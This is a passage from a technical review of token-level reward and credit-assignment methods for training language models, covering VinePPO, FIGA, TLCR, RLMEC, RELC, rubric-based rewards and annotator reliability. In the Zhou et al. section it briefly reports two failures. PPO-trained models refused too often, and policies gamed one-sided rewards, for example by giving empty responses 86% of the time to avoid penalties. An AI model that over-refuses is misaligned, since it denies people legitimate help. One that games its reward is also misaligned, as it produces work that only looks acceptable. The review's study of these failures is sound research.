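VinePPO replaces the value network with direct measurement. A language model can continue from any partial text, so the method returns to an intermediate point, lets the policy finish the response *K* times, and averages the rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

In the boiling-water example, suppose that of ten continuations of "Water boils at", six contain "100", one contains "90" and three contain other numbers. With the earlier scores of 2, −1 and −2 respectively, the average is (12 − 1 − 6)/10 = 0.5. Every continuation of "Water boils at 90" scores −1, so the advantage of "90" is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, which is the correct value.

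Real samples would rarely match the probabilities so closely. With nine continuations, the estimate of the value before the number would typically be off by about 0.6, and halving that error takes four times as many continuations. But these errors are not systematic, whereas a value network can be wrong in the same way every time. The scorer is also applied only to finished responses, which avoids the problem that RED and SCAR have with fragments.

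On GSM8K and MATH, *VinePPO* reports better results than PPO and the other baselines, in as little as a third of the training time. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the baselines at the same training accuracy, so its policies seem to generalize better. The experiments reward correct answers and do not test the method on human preferences, where a reward model would have to score every continuation.

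Zhang cautions that feeding a partial text back into a model doesn't restore the exact internal state the model had while writing it, which can add noise to the estimates. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure that noise.

Tran, Yao and Yu, in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, also do without a value network. Their method, Prefix-to-Tree, arranges responses to the same prompt in a tree that branches where the responses diverge. It estimates the value of each point in the tree as the average reward of all the responses that pass through it. If ten responses begin "Water boils at", their average reward estimates the value just before the number. However, long responses usually diverge early, and after that a branch may contain only one response.

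### Showing the value function other rollouts

Manvi and colleagues keep the value network but also give it other rollouts to the same prompt, together with their rewards. They argue that an ordinary value function has to infer from a partial response both what the reward function rewards and what the policy is likely to do next. The other rollouts provide evidence about both. The value function is needed only during training, so it can use this information even though the policy never receives it.

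Their method, in-context value learning, puts these rollouts in the value function's input. For a group of *g* rollouts, it minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{g} \sum_t \big(V(s_t^{(i)}, \mathcal{I}^{-i}) - R(x,y^{(i)})\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{I}^{-i}$ contains all the rollouts and rewards in the group except number *i*. (With rewards of 0 or 1, they use a classification loss instead.) If the input includes a rewarded answer with "100" and an unrewarded one with "90", the value function can lower its estimate as soon as a new rollout reaches "90". It doesn't need to know the boiling point of water.

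The value function's input must exclude the rollout being evaluated. Otherwise, the function could copy that rollout's reward as its prediction at every token, leaving no differences from which to calculate credit. When Manvi and colleagues included the rollout, the training loss fell to zero, and the estimates had no correlation with those of the proper method.

They trained the value function from Qwen3-1.7B on math problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. To check it, they chose nine points in each of 16 rollouts and sampled eight continuations from each point. The average squared error fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of each rollout, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third, and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third. Other rollouts helped more than the correct answer did, which suggests that knowing how the policy behaves is an important part of the task.

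Manvi and colleagues then trained the policy on 1,024 new rollouts. They kept the value function fixed and compared two settings of λ. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the difficult AIME 2025 competition and on MATH 500.

| Training method | λ | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.5 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | | 19.0 | 79.6 |
| PPO, ordinary value function | 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 |
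| PPO, in-context value function | 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 |
| PPO, ordinary value function | 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 |
| PPO, in-context value function | 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 |

The better value function raised AIME accuracy by almost 18 points with λ at 0 but made little difference with λ at 0.99, where PPO depends mostly on the final reward. Both value functions were trained on the same existing rollouts, so this comparison isolates the effect of the extra input. The lead over GRPO is harder to interpret because GRPO used only the 1,024 new rollouts and had no value function trained on the larger dataset.

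The experiments use one small model on math problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Manvi and colleagues also computed the value estimates once, before policy training began. In a longer run, the rollouts in the value function's input would have to change as the policy changed.

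## AI annotators that mark good and bad tokens

The methods described so far infer token scores from judgments of whole responses. An AI annotator can use knowledge of the subject instead. For example, a language model that has learned the boiling point of water can identify "90" as the error in "Water boils at 90 degrees Celsius." Some researchers have the annotator rewrite the response and then compute which tokens changed, while others have it mark the good and bad parts.

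### Labels from a minimal rewrite

*Beyond Imitation* and *TLCR* both compare a response with its rewritten version using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* tokens of the original and the first *j* tokens of the revision. A program computes it step by step:

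$$d(i,j) = \min\big\{\, d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c \,\big\}$$

The value *c* is 0 if token *i* of the original matches token *j* of the revision, and 1 otherwise. The three options are to delete a token, add one, or keep or replace one. Tracing the options that give the minimum edit distance back from the end shows which tokens changed. Deleted and replaced tokens in the original get a negative label, new tokens in the revision get a positive label, and all others are neutral.

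Suppose the annotator changes the wrong boiling-water answer to "Water boils at about 100 degrees Celsius". The distance is 2, for one replacement and one addition:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Water | boils | at | | 90 | degrees | Celsius |
| Label | neutral | neutral | neutral | | negative | neutral | neutral |
| Revision | Water | boils | at | about | 100 | degrees | Celsius |
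| Label | neutral | neutral | neutral | positive | positive | neutral | neutral |

Comparing the answers position by position would have paired "degrees" with "100" and "Celsius" with "degrees", and marked both words as changed. Edit distance avoids this, but it treats all edits alike, so "about" gets the same positive label as "100". In both methods, the annotator is therefore told to change as little as possible.

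### FIGA

FIGA, the method in *Beyond Imitation*, uses these labels as weights in a supervised loss. The researchers built its dataset in three steps:

1. Alpaca-7B, the model they wanted to improve, answered prompts from five public datasets.
2. A reward model scored each answer and the dataset's own reference answer. The researchers kept only prompts with a poor answer, a good reference and a large gap between the two.
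3. ChatGPT identified the main fault in the answer, such as inaccuracy or lack of detail, and made minor corrections with the reference as a guide.

This left 17,333 pairs. On average, the revisions were 39 edits away from the original answers, and the references were 76 edits away. The revisions closed a little over half of the gap in reward score between the originals and the references, so each edit in a revision improved the score only slightly more than each edit in a reference did. With so many edits per pair, many of the labeled tokens probably weren't decisive.

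If *ỹ* is the revised response and *ŷ* the original, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \sum_{\text{positive } \tilde y_t} \log \pi(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) + \beta \sum_{\text{negative } \hat y_t} \log \pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

with α at 1 and β at 0.5. Neutral tokens have a weight of zero. In the boiling-water example with only the number changed, this is −log π("100") + 0.5 log π("90"), with both probabilities taken after "Water boils at". Training makes "100" more likely and "90" less likely, and doesn't directly target the other words.

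The second term has no lower limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability of "90" approaches zero. Training could therefore keep lowering the probability of a word that the policy has already stopped using. FIGA avoids this by penalizing a bad token only if its probability is above about 0.55. In the running example, where the policy gives "90" a probability of 0.1, FIGA would make "100" more likely but would not penalize "90".

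The researchers tested variants of the method. The score is an average over seven tests with different scales.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (Alpaca-7B) | 31.7 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| FIGA without any penalty for bad tokens | 34.2 |
| FIGA with a penalty for every bad token | 28.1 |
| FIGA with the references in place of the revisions | 31.1 |
| ChatGPT chooses the good tokens, no penalty for bad ones | 31.6 |

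Most of the gain came from encouraging good tokens, and penalizing every bad token made the model worse than it was before training. Minimal revisions also worked much better than the references. The last row is one of the few direct comparisons between the two ways of getting labels. With no penalty in either case, training on labels from edit distance scored 2.6 points higher than training on labels from ChatGPT, although that result comes from a 2023 model and one prompt.

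FIGA's annotator works once, before training. Nothing judges the policy's new responses, so its later mistakes go uncorrected.

### TLCR

*TLCR* also uses its annotator only once. Because GPT-4 sees the preferred response when it revises the rejected one, it doesn't have to guess what people wanted. A second model, a discriminator *D* based on Llama 2 7B, learns the labels and scores every rollout. For each token, it estimates the probability that the token is positive, given the prompt and the text before it. The training targets are 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During PPO, each token gets the reward

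$$r_t = 2D(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - 1$$

If *D* is 0.9 for "100", 0.1 for "90" and 0.5 for the other words, the rewards are 0.8, −0.8 and 0.

This reward has a simple interpretation. The training loss is lowest when *D* equals the average target for a token in its context. If the token is positive with probability *p*<sub>+</sub>, negative with probability *p*<sub>−</sub> and neutral otherwise, that average is *p*<sub>+</sub> + 0.5(1 − *p*<sub>+</sub> − *p*<sub>−</sub>). Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives

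$$r_t = p_+ - p_-$$

The reward is therefore an average of labels, each of which is +1, 0 or −1. A reward near zero can mean that a token is harmless, or that GPT-4 labeled similar tokens good about as often as bad.

The discriminator takes context into account. In one example, a response lists the first ten prime numbers correctly and then repeats the list several times. The discriminator gives the first list positive scores and the repetitions negative ones. In another, an answer names a company's chief executive but gives the wrong starting year, and only the last two digits of the year get a negative score. The discriminator matches GPT-4's labels about 81% of the time.

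### When the fault is an omission

Suppose the question asks for the boiling point in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the policy answers "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius". The annotator would probably add "or 212 degrees Fahrenheit". Because this edit only adds words, the four new words are labeled positive and the original words are all labeled neutral, so the policy's response gets no negative labels even though it is incomplete.

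This matters less for FIGA, which trains on the revision and can directly make "or" more likely after "Celsius". TLCR rewards only what the policy writes. The incomplete answer gets a reward of about 0, and a complete one gets extra reward for the added words. PPO can learn from that difference only if the policy sometimes writes the complete answer on its own.

The end-of-sequence token in the incomplete answer does deserve blame, because stopping after "Celsius" has a negative advantage if the policy might otherwise have continued with the Fahrenheit figure. Edit distance does not mark this token because the revision ends with the same one, and the minimum-distance alignment matches the two.

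### Rewards from a rewriter's predictions

A model trained to rewrite responses also gives a probability for each next token, and these probabilities can serve as rewards. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, call their version RLMEC. Before training, Claude 2 receives wrong solutions together with correct ones. It finds the first wrong step in each and rewrites the solution with few changes. A smaller model learns to do the same and then scores every rollout:

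$$r_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(P_{\text{rewriter}}(y_t \mid x, s, y, y_{<t}) - 0.5,\; a,\; b\big)$$

Here *s* is the correct solution, and clipping keeps the reward between *a* and *b*, which are −0.1 and 0 for a wrong solution and 0 and 0.5 for a correct one. If the rewriter gives "90" a probability of 0.02, clipping raises the reward from −0.48 to −0.1. In a correct solution, the rewriter would copy nearly every token with high probability, so nearly every token gets almost 0.5. RLMEC thus distinguishes between tokens mainly in wrong solutions, where the penalties are small.

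RLMEC also has the rewriter correct the policy's wrong solutions, and trains the policy to imitate the corrected versions. This part of the loss gives extra weight to the changed tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately with 13-billion-parameter models. The table gives accuracy on two sets of general questions (ECQA and ARC) and two sets of math problems.

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU math |
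|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLMEC | 76.1 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.5 | 65.2 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.8 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 44.5 |
| Imitation only | 77.9 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| Token rewards without imitation | 74.3 | 61.3 | 7.4 | 20.1 |

Token rewards without imitation made the model worse on all four tests and left it almost unable to solve GSM8K problems. With imitation, token-level supervision raised scores by less than a point on three tests and slightly lowered the fourth. Most of the benefit came from learning to write the corrected solutions. In the same study, FIGA lowered average accuracy on general questions from 64.7% to 55.2%, so its success in the original experiments may not carry over to other tasks.

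In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (AAAI 2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues train their own scoring model on ordinary preference pairs instead of using an outside annotator. The model learns to turn a rejected response into the preferred one, and to copy a response that is already the preferred one. It then scores every rollout. It first writes its own version of the response, and each token in the rollout gets +1 until the two versions differ. From that point on, the model predicts each next token from the policy's own text so far, and the policy's token gets 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't.

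The table compares the rewards in the boiling-water example, assuming that each model recognizes the right answer.

| | Water | boils | at | 100 or 90 | degrees | Celsius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLCR, answer with 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| RLMEC, answer with 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, answer with 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| TLCR, answer with 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
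| RLMEC, answer with 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, answer with 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both prediction-based methods can handle the omission better than edit distance. After "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", a good rewriter would give "or" a high probability and the end-of-sequence token a low one. If the implementation also scores the end-of-sequence token, it penalizes stopping there.

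Zhou and colleagues trained 2- and 7-billion-parameter models for safe dialogue and two kinds of summarization. GPT-4 preferred PPO with their token rewards to ordinary PPO in 77% of comparisons on average. When they instead added up the token rewards and gave the total at the end of the response, PPO still beat the ordinary version about 74% of the time. So most of the gain came from judging the whole response better, and little came from placing rewards on particular tokens.

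The placement of rewards mattered more in the safety task. Ordinary PPO taught the models to refuse too often, and the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score fell from −2.7 to −12.2. It fell to −8.2 with the summed reward and only to −4.0 with token rewards. The method also needs both positive and negative rewards. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive ones, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to give an empty response in 86% of cases, because that avoids every penalty. Policies trained with TLCR also exploited one-sided rewards.

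### A critic that marks spans

An annotator can also mark parts of a response without rewriting it. In RELC, which Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, introduced, a language model acts as a critic of every rollout. Its prompt contains a description of the task, usually three worked examples and the policy's output, and sometimes the reward the output received. The critic picks out spans that helped or hurt. Each token in a good span gets +1, each token in a bad span gets −1, and all others get 0. PPO then uses

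$$r_t = \alpha_1 r_t^{\text{real}} + \alpha_2 r_t^{\text{critic}}$$

The last token still receives the real reward, with a weight of 1. The critic's rewards have a weight of 0.2 for sentiment control, 0.5 for detoxification and 0.1 for summarization. If the critic marked "90" as bad at a weight of 0.2, that word would get a reward of −0.2, and the last token, "Celsius", would still get the answer's real reward of −1.

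Even with a small weight, the critic's rewards can outweigh the score they are supposed to explain, because they add up over a span. In detoxification, the real reward runs from 0 to 1, but a three-token insult receives a total penalty of 1.5. Unlike the rewards in potential-based shaping, the critic's rewards don't cancel out over a response, so they can also change which policy is best.

For the detoxification test, Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, with GPT-3.5 as the critic. The trained model then wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers measured their toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. The RELC model produced at least one toxic continuation for 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 4.4% for PPO and 52% for the original model. RELC's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, as measured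 with another language model.

The PPO figure comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But the gap was also large when Llama 2 7B served as both policy and critic, with 3.7% for RELC and 12.5% for PPO. This result also shows that the annotator doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. Finding an insult is probably easier than avoiding one in every continuation. Randomly placed marks didn't help.

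RELC also did better than PPO on the other two tasks. With GPT-2 large as the policy, it continued negative prompts in a positive tone 59% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO. Its summaries of Reddit posts scored 3.88 with the reward model, compared with 3.25 for PPO's. Human raters preferred RELC's summaries for coverage, coherence and factual accuracy in a sample of 200.

All three tasks suit a critic that marks specific words, because toxicity and sentiment usually lie in particular phrases, and invented facts in a summary are also visible in the text. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed critic may have more trouble as the policy improves, and suggest training the critic too.

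### Written critiques

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines marks of +1 or −1 with written critiques, which explain what is wrong with a response in a way the marks can't. Before training, GPT-4o reasons about each sample response, then writes a critique and lists the good and bad spans that the critique supports. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to produce both the critique and the spans. During training, it produces them for every rollout, and PPO uses the spans as token rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The paper reports better results than ordinary PPO on summarization, code and question answering.

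In experiments, labeling fewer tokens worked better. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o labeled about 30% of the tokens in one summarization dataset. A denser version labeled 70%, but the extra labels added noise by marking stylistic or irrelevant words.

The trained model reproduced the labels better on code than on general questions. On code, 84% of the tokens it marked as bad were bad according to the reference labels, and it found 71% of all the bad tokens. On general questions, these figures were 46% and 22%. Faults in code may be easier to locate because a particular line is often responsible.

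A critique of an omission can lead to penalties on the wrong tokens. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's concern that a manuscript may be rejected. The spans marked as bad are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Those phrases may have other faults, but removing them wouldn't supply the missing information.

Wang and colleagues also argue that token rewards are nearly three times as effective as a final reward for early credit assignment. The number comes from a discount in PPO that shrinks a reward by about 5% for each token of distance, so a reward 20 tokens away shrinks to about 36% of its size, while one on the token itself keeps its full size. This figure is calculated rather than measured. It assumes the rewards are placed correctly, and the advantage disappears if PPO doesn't discount.

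Two papers from late 2026 use critiques without converting them into marks. They use self-distillation, which gives a model extra information and trains the same model to behave similarly without it. Given a critique that 90 is wrong, the model might lower the probability of "90" from 0.1 to 0.001 and leave that of "degrees" almost unchanged. The change in log probability, −4.6 for "90", serves as a token-level signal. In principle, a critique about the missing Fahrenheit figure could lower the probability of stopping in the same way.

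*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) tests where such signals fall, using logic puzzles and math problems. The informed copy receives a critique of the rollout, and the researchers compare its effect with a placebo, a borrowed critique. They found a correction only when the critique pointed inside the part that people labeled as wrong. The signal therefore depends on the critic finding the error in each new rollout.

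*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) applies self-distillation to models that compare two responses. Some preference data include a written reason for the choice, but training with a reward for the correct verdict doesn't use it. Because these reasons come with the data, no annotator has to comment on each rollout.

People can supply such feedback too, though usually for larger units. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training a coding agent on positive, neutral and negative labels derived from human feedback. Each label applies to every token the agent produced in response to one user request, so the method doesn't identify the faulty line.

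### From checklists to tokens

Rubrics, which are checklists of requirements for a response, are another recent source of labels. A judge model normally checks each requirement, and the results become one score. *Grad2Reward* (2026) aims to turn such true-or-false verdicts on each rollout into dense rewards.

In *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a strong language model marks which parts of sample responses are relevant to each requirement before training begins. To get examples of failure, the researchers have GPT-5.2 make the smallest change that breaks a requirement, the reverse of the rewriting in FIGA and TLCR. They also hide one of the requirements from a model and have it respond. A discriminator learns from about 63,000 labeled examples to give each token a relevance *p*<sub>*t*</sub> between 0 and 1.

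During training, the system processes every rollout as follows:

1. Simple rules check requirements such as length limits, and a judge model checks the others. Each requirement gets +1 if the response meets it and −1 if not.
2. The discriminator estimates each token's relevance to each requirement. Multiplying this by +1 or −1 gives the token's reward for that requirement.
3. The system standardizes these rewards within the response by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then averages them over all requirements.
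4. It adds half of the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole response.

Suppose the only requirement is to state the correct boiling point, and the two boiling-water answers are the only rollouts. Their whole-response advantages are +1 and −1. If only the number is relevant, the calculation gives:

| | Water | boils | at | 100 or 90 | degrees | Celsius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token reward, answer with 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
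| After standardizing | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −2.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Final advantage, answer with 90 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −2.12 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Final advantage, answer with 100 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.12 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The harmless words in the wrong answer still get some blame, but much less than the number.

Under the annotation rules, no token counts as relevant when a response omits something it should include, so all token rewards should be zero. Only the whole-response advantage then applies, as in ordinary GRPO. The same happens when a requirement concerns the entire text, such as writing only in capital letters, because all tokens are equally relevant. Token-level rewards therefore help mainly when a particular passage meets or breaks a requirement.

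The discriminator's estimates will rarely be exactly equal, and standardizing them can magnify tiny differences. If the discriminator gives one word in an incomplete six-word answer a relevance of 0.02 and the others 0.01, the formula gives that word −2.24, the same value as for the wrong number above. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes such cases as naturally neutral, but that holds only if the estimates are equal or the implementation suppresses small variations.

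The researchers trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On average, the share of prompts for which a response met every requirement was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the best methods that rewarded only whole responses. They also compared different token weights for Qwen3-4B on three instruction-following tests.

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
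| Before reinforcement learning | 83.4 | 31.0 | 56.1 |
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 |
| Equal (whole-response reward only) | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 |
| Discriminator trained on labels from a simple prompt | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 |
| Discriminator trained with the full annotation rules | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 |

Random weights did much worse than equal weights on two of the tests, perhaps because standardizing makes random differences count as much as meaningful ones. The annotation rules also mattered. When the labels came from a simple prompt that asked only for the relevant passages, the model did worse on IFBench than with no token-level credit.

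## How far token-level rewards can be trusted

Zhou and colleagues questioned the reliability of automatic token rewards in general terms. Researchers can test it by checking whether token labels match what people would mark, whether rewards fall on the tokens that affected the outcome, and whether training on the rewards improves the policy. The results of these checks can differ. The experiment with noisy RED credits showed that inaccurate token rewards can still improve training.

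### Do token labels match human judgment?

TLCR's discriminator agreed with GPT-4's labels for 81.4% of tokens, which *TLCR* presents as evidence that the discriminator matches human preferences. But the researchers considered human token labels too difficult to collect, so the figure measures agreement with another model. It also depends on how common each label is. In the boiling-water pair, ten of the twelve words are neutral, so a model that labeled every word neutral would be right for 83% of them.

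Zhou and colleagues gave three examples of T-REG's rewards. In one, a user wants only the first letter of "Test" capitalized, but the response is entirely in capitals. The T-REG model gives this response a negative reward, while a model trained with ordinary DPO gives it a positive one. They acknowledged that these examples are not a systematic test, and in December 2024 they knew of no benchmark for token rewards.

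*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related benchmark, built with an annotation tool for correcting responses. A person replaces the first inappropriate token, the model continues from there, and the two repeat this until the response is acceptable. The benchmark has 652 acceptable responses and 1,474 that needed a correction, mostly in Chinese and about images. A model has to accept the good responses and find and fix the first error in the others. The table gives percentages for five of the models tested.

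| Model | Good responses accepted | First error located | Located and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 15.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro | 9.7 | 21.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.6 | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 26.4 | 18.5 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.4 | 15.3 | 10.2 |

GPT-6 was the best at finding errors, but it failed to accept 83% of the good responses. Token rewards from such an annotator would penalize many words that people consider fine.

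The scores for locating errors look low partly because people also disagree. In a smaller study, Yang and colleagues collected four independent corrections of the same response for each of 21 prompts. Two annotators chose the same token 31% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random choices, and they chose tokens within four positions of each other 44% of the time. When they chose the same token, they agreed on the replacement 69% of the time, so they agreed on the whole correction in about 21% of comparisons. GPT-6's 15.8% is not far below that, although it was measured on a different set of responses.

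The tool also colors each token by its probability, and one annotator reported checking improbable tokens first. The coloring may have raised agreement between annotators and drawn their attention away from errors in high-probability tokens.

Some disagreement about which tokens to mark is harmless. If an answer reads "Water boils at 212 degrees Celsius", one person may replace the number and another may change "Celsius" to "Fahrenheit". They agree about what is wrong, and a reward based on either correction could teach the policy to write a true sentence. Disagreement about whether the text contains an error at all is more serious.

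Both kinds probably contribute to the results in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where people and models marked errors in summaries. The study measures agreement with F1, which is 1 if two annotators mark exactly the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. In one set of summaries, the F1 between two people was 0.20 under strict matching and 0.34 under lenient matching. GPT-4o's agreement with one of them was 0.09 and 0.19. In another set, the two people's agreement was only 0.11 and 0.28.

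GPT-4o marked 258 errors in the first set, while the two people marked 176 and 154. When the researchers told the models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct mark, the models marked even more errors. These results, along with GPT-6's bias against accepting good responses, suggest that AI annotators tend to find too many faults.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports better agreement. Several language models looked for the erroneous token in a response, and people approved most of the locations chosen by a majority of the models. But approving a suggestion is easier than finding the error independently, and the approval rates exclude cases in which the models disagreed.

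Labels for larger units are a poor substitute for token labels. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two reward models that score the steps of math solutions, giving every token the score of its step. These scores identified wrong tokens less well than a detector trained on individual tokens. The reference labels came from o3 and GPT-5, so this test also measures agreement with AI.

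Rewards that come from prompting a model, as T-REG's do, have passed an easier test. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports that when details such as a user's preference for mornings were added to a prompt, the probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B changed mainly on the words related to that detail. This test was easier because the prompt contained the relevant fact, whereas a model has to know the boiling point of water to penalize "90".

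### Do rewards fall on the tokens that affected the outcome?

Even a person's label is a judgment about only one version of a text, so researchers have to change a token to find out whether it affected the outcome.

Few methods can avoid this problem by checking each step directly. In Zhang's audit of 42 credit-assignment methods, two researchers independently recorded which of six difficulties each method is presented as addressing. The most common difficulty, recorded for 32 methods, was that intermediate steps are hard to verify. This count doesn't show whether the methods assign credit correctly, and the 42 methods are not a random sample of the field.

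*TIDE* (2026) tests token scores against two sets of labels on 500 correct math solutions with 412,000 candidate tokens. For the first set, a large language model marks the tokens that seem pivotal, such as those that make a substitution or a deduction. For the second, the researchers change each candidate token eight times, have the solution worked out again, and count the token as pivotal if the outcome changes. Because every solution is correct, the test can identify tokens that a good solution depends on, but not the errors that ruined a bad one.

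The method in *How Much, Then Where* (2026) assigns credit to each action of an agent, then divides it among the action's tokens. To test the division, the researchers replaced tokens in simulated household tasks with words of the same part of speech and similar frequency. In actions with positive credit, replacing high-credit tokens and replacing low-credit tokens led to success rates 13.7 percentage points apart. When they instead grouped the tokens by how improbable they were under the model, the gap was 4.8 points. The credits therefore contain information about how tokens affect success that the model's probabilities don't, but this information is limited. Among equally improbable tokens, credit predicted a token's effect with a score of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

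Accuracy averaged over all tokens can be misleading, because a labeler that is right on 95% of them could still be wrong on most of the few that matter. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training substantially changed the probabilities of only a small subset of tokens, and experiments that mixed token choices from the models before and after training showed that the gains depended on that subset.

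### Replay noise

VinePPO and similar methods feed a partial text back into the model, which need not restore the state in which the model wrote it.

As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token. When it reads the same text as a prompt, it calculates them again, often alongside different requests and with the additions in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the order slightly changes the results. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the continuation may then be different.

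Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this affects token credit. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 40 grade-school math problems, and went as follows:

1. Have the model write eight solutions to each problem, and select tokens where its two best candidates had similar probabilities.
2. Return to the stored state before each of these tokens. Continue four times with the original token and four times with the best alternative. The token's credit is the difference between the two shares of correct answers.
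3. Repeat the measurement from the stored state, with the same random seeds.
4. Clear the stored state, feed the text back in and repeat the measurement again.

Matteson then checked how often a token's credit changed between positive, zero and negative, leaving out tokens whose credit was zero in every measurement. This happened for 33.8% of tokens after re-feeding and for 15.1% when the measurement was simply repeated, so re-feeding accounted for about 19 percentage points. Across six configurations with three models, this difference ranged from 14 to 28 points.

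Most of these changes were small. Only 3.9% of the tokens switched between positive and negative after re-feeding. The other changes were to or from zero, which a single continuation can cause, because one different answer out of four changes the credit by 0.25. The average change was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so replay noise should make VinePPO's updates noisier without consistently pushing them in the wrong direction.

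This problem is bigger for methods that select individual tokens as critical. Matteson selected all tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. Of the tokens selected before or after re-feeding, 68% were selected both times. The overlap between two measurements from the stored state was 84%, so even a perfect replay would not have made the selection fully reproducible.

A known fix is to use software that always performs the additions in the same order, whatever other requests the computer is handling. This software runs more slowly, but it made all three measurements identical in a check on ten problems. The noise rates apply only to close decisions in one type of math problem and would probably be lower for ordinary tokens.

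Estimating credit more accurately can also require many more samples. In their work on in-context value learning, Manvi and colleagues gave the value function more rollouts to compare and found that the error in its credit estimates was roughly proportional to the number of rollouts to the power of −0.16. Doubling the number of rollouts therefore reduced the error by only about 10%.

### Does training on token rewards improve the policy?

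Many of the experiments described so far found that token rewards improved a policy, but the improvement may not come from putting the rewards on the right tokens. Cao and colleagues tested this possibility with RELC, in which an AI critic marks good and bad spans. In the detoxification task, they placed the marks at random, keeping the share of marked tokens at a running average of the critic's share. Training then went no better than with the final reward alone. They concluded that RELC works because the critic assigns credit accurately.

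The experiment shows that the critic's marks contain useful information and that frequent rewards alone aren't enough, but it doesn't show that the marks' exact positions matter. The critic marks more bad tokens in a toxic response than in a harmless one, so the number of marks also indicates which responses are bad. Placing marks randomly at an average rate removes most of that information along with the positions. In the same task, the critic's marks without the final reward worked better than the final reward alone, so they evidently contain information about the quality of the whole response. A stricter control would shuffle the marks within each response, which keeps their total the same.

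*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) isolates the effect of placement more cleanly. It concerns training with several rewards at once, such as three rewards for turning a question into a database query. The baseline, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward and gives every token the sum. The new method, MRTPO, calculates the same advantages but assigns each one only to the tokens its reward concerns. MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries by 1.3 and 1.6 points in two comparisons, and it had the best average on all three tasks tested. The two methods differ only in where they put the advantages, so the gain must come from placement.

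The source of the token rewards also matters. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) introduces P2T, which extracts token credit from an existing reward model that judges reasoning steps. Across six benchmarks, P2T improved average accuracy by 7.2% over GRPO, which gives every token the same advantage. It beat PRIME, which learns a reward model from final outcomes during training, by 4.7%, and SPRO, which uses the policy's own log-ratios, by 2.3%.

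The paper's explanation is that P2T's credit reflects whether a step is correct, while SPRO's reflects only how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This can't fully explain the results, because PRIME learns from both correct and incorrect answers and still did worse than SPRO. All three beat GRPO, so imperfect token rewards were better than none in this experiment.

### Accurate reward models and worse policies

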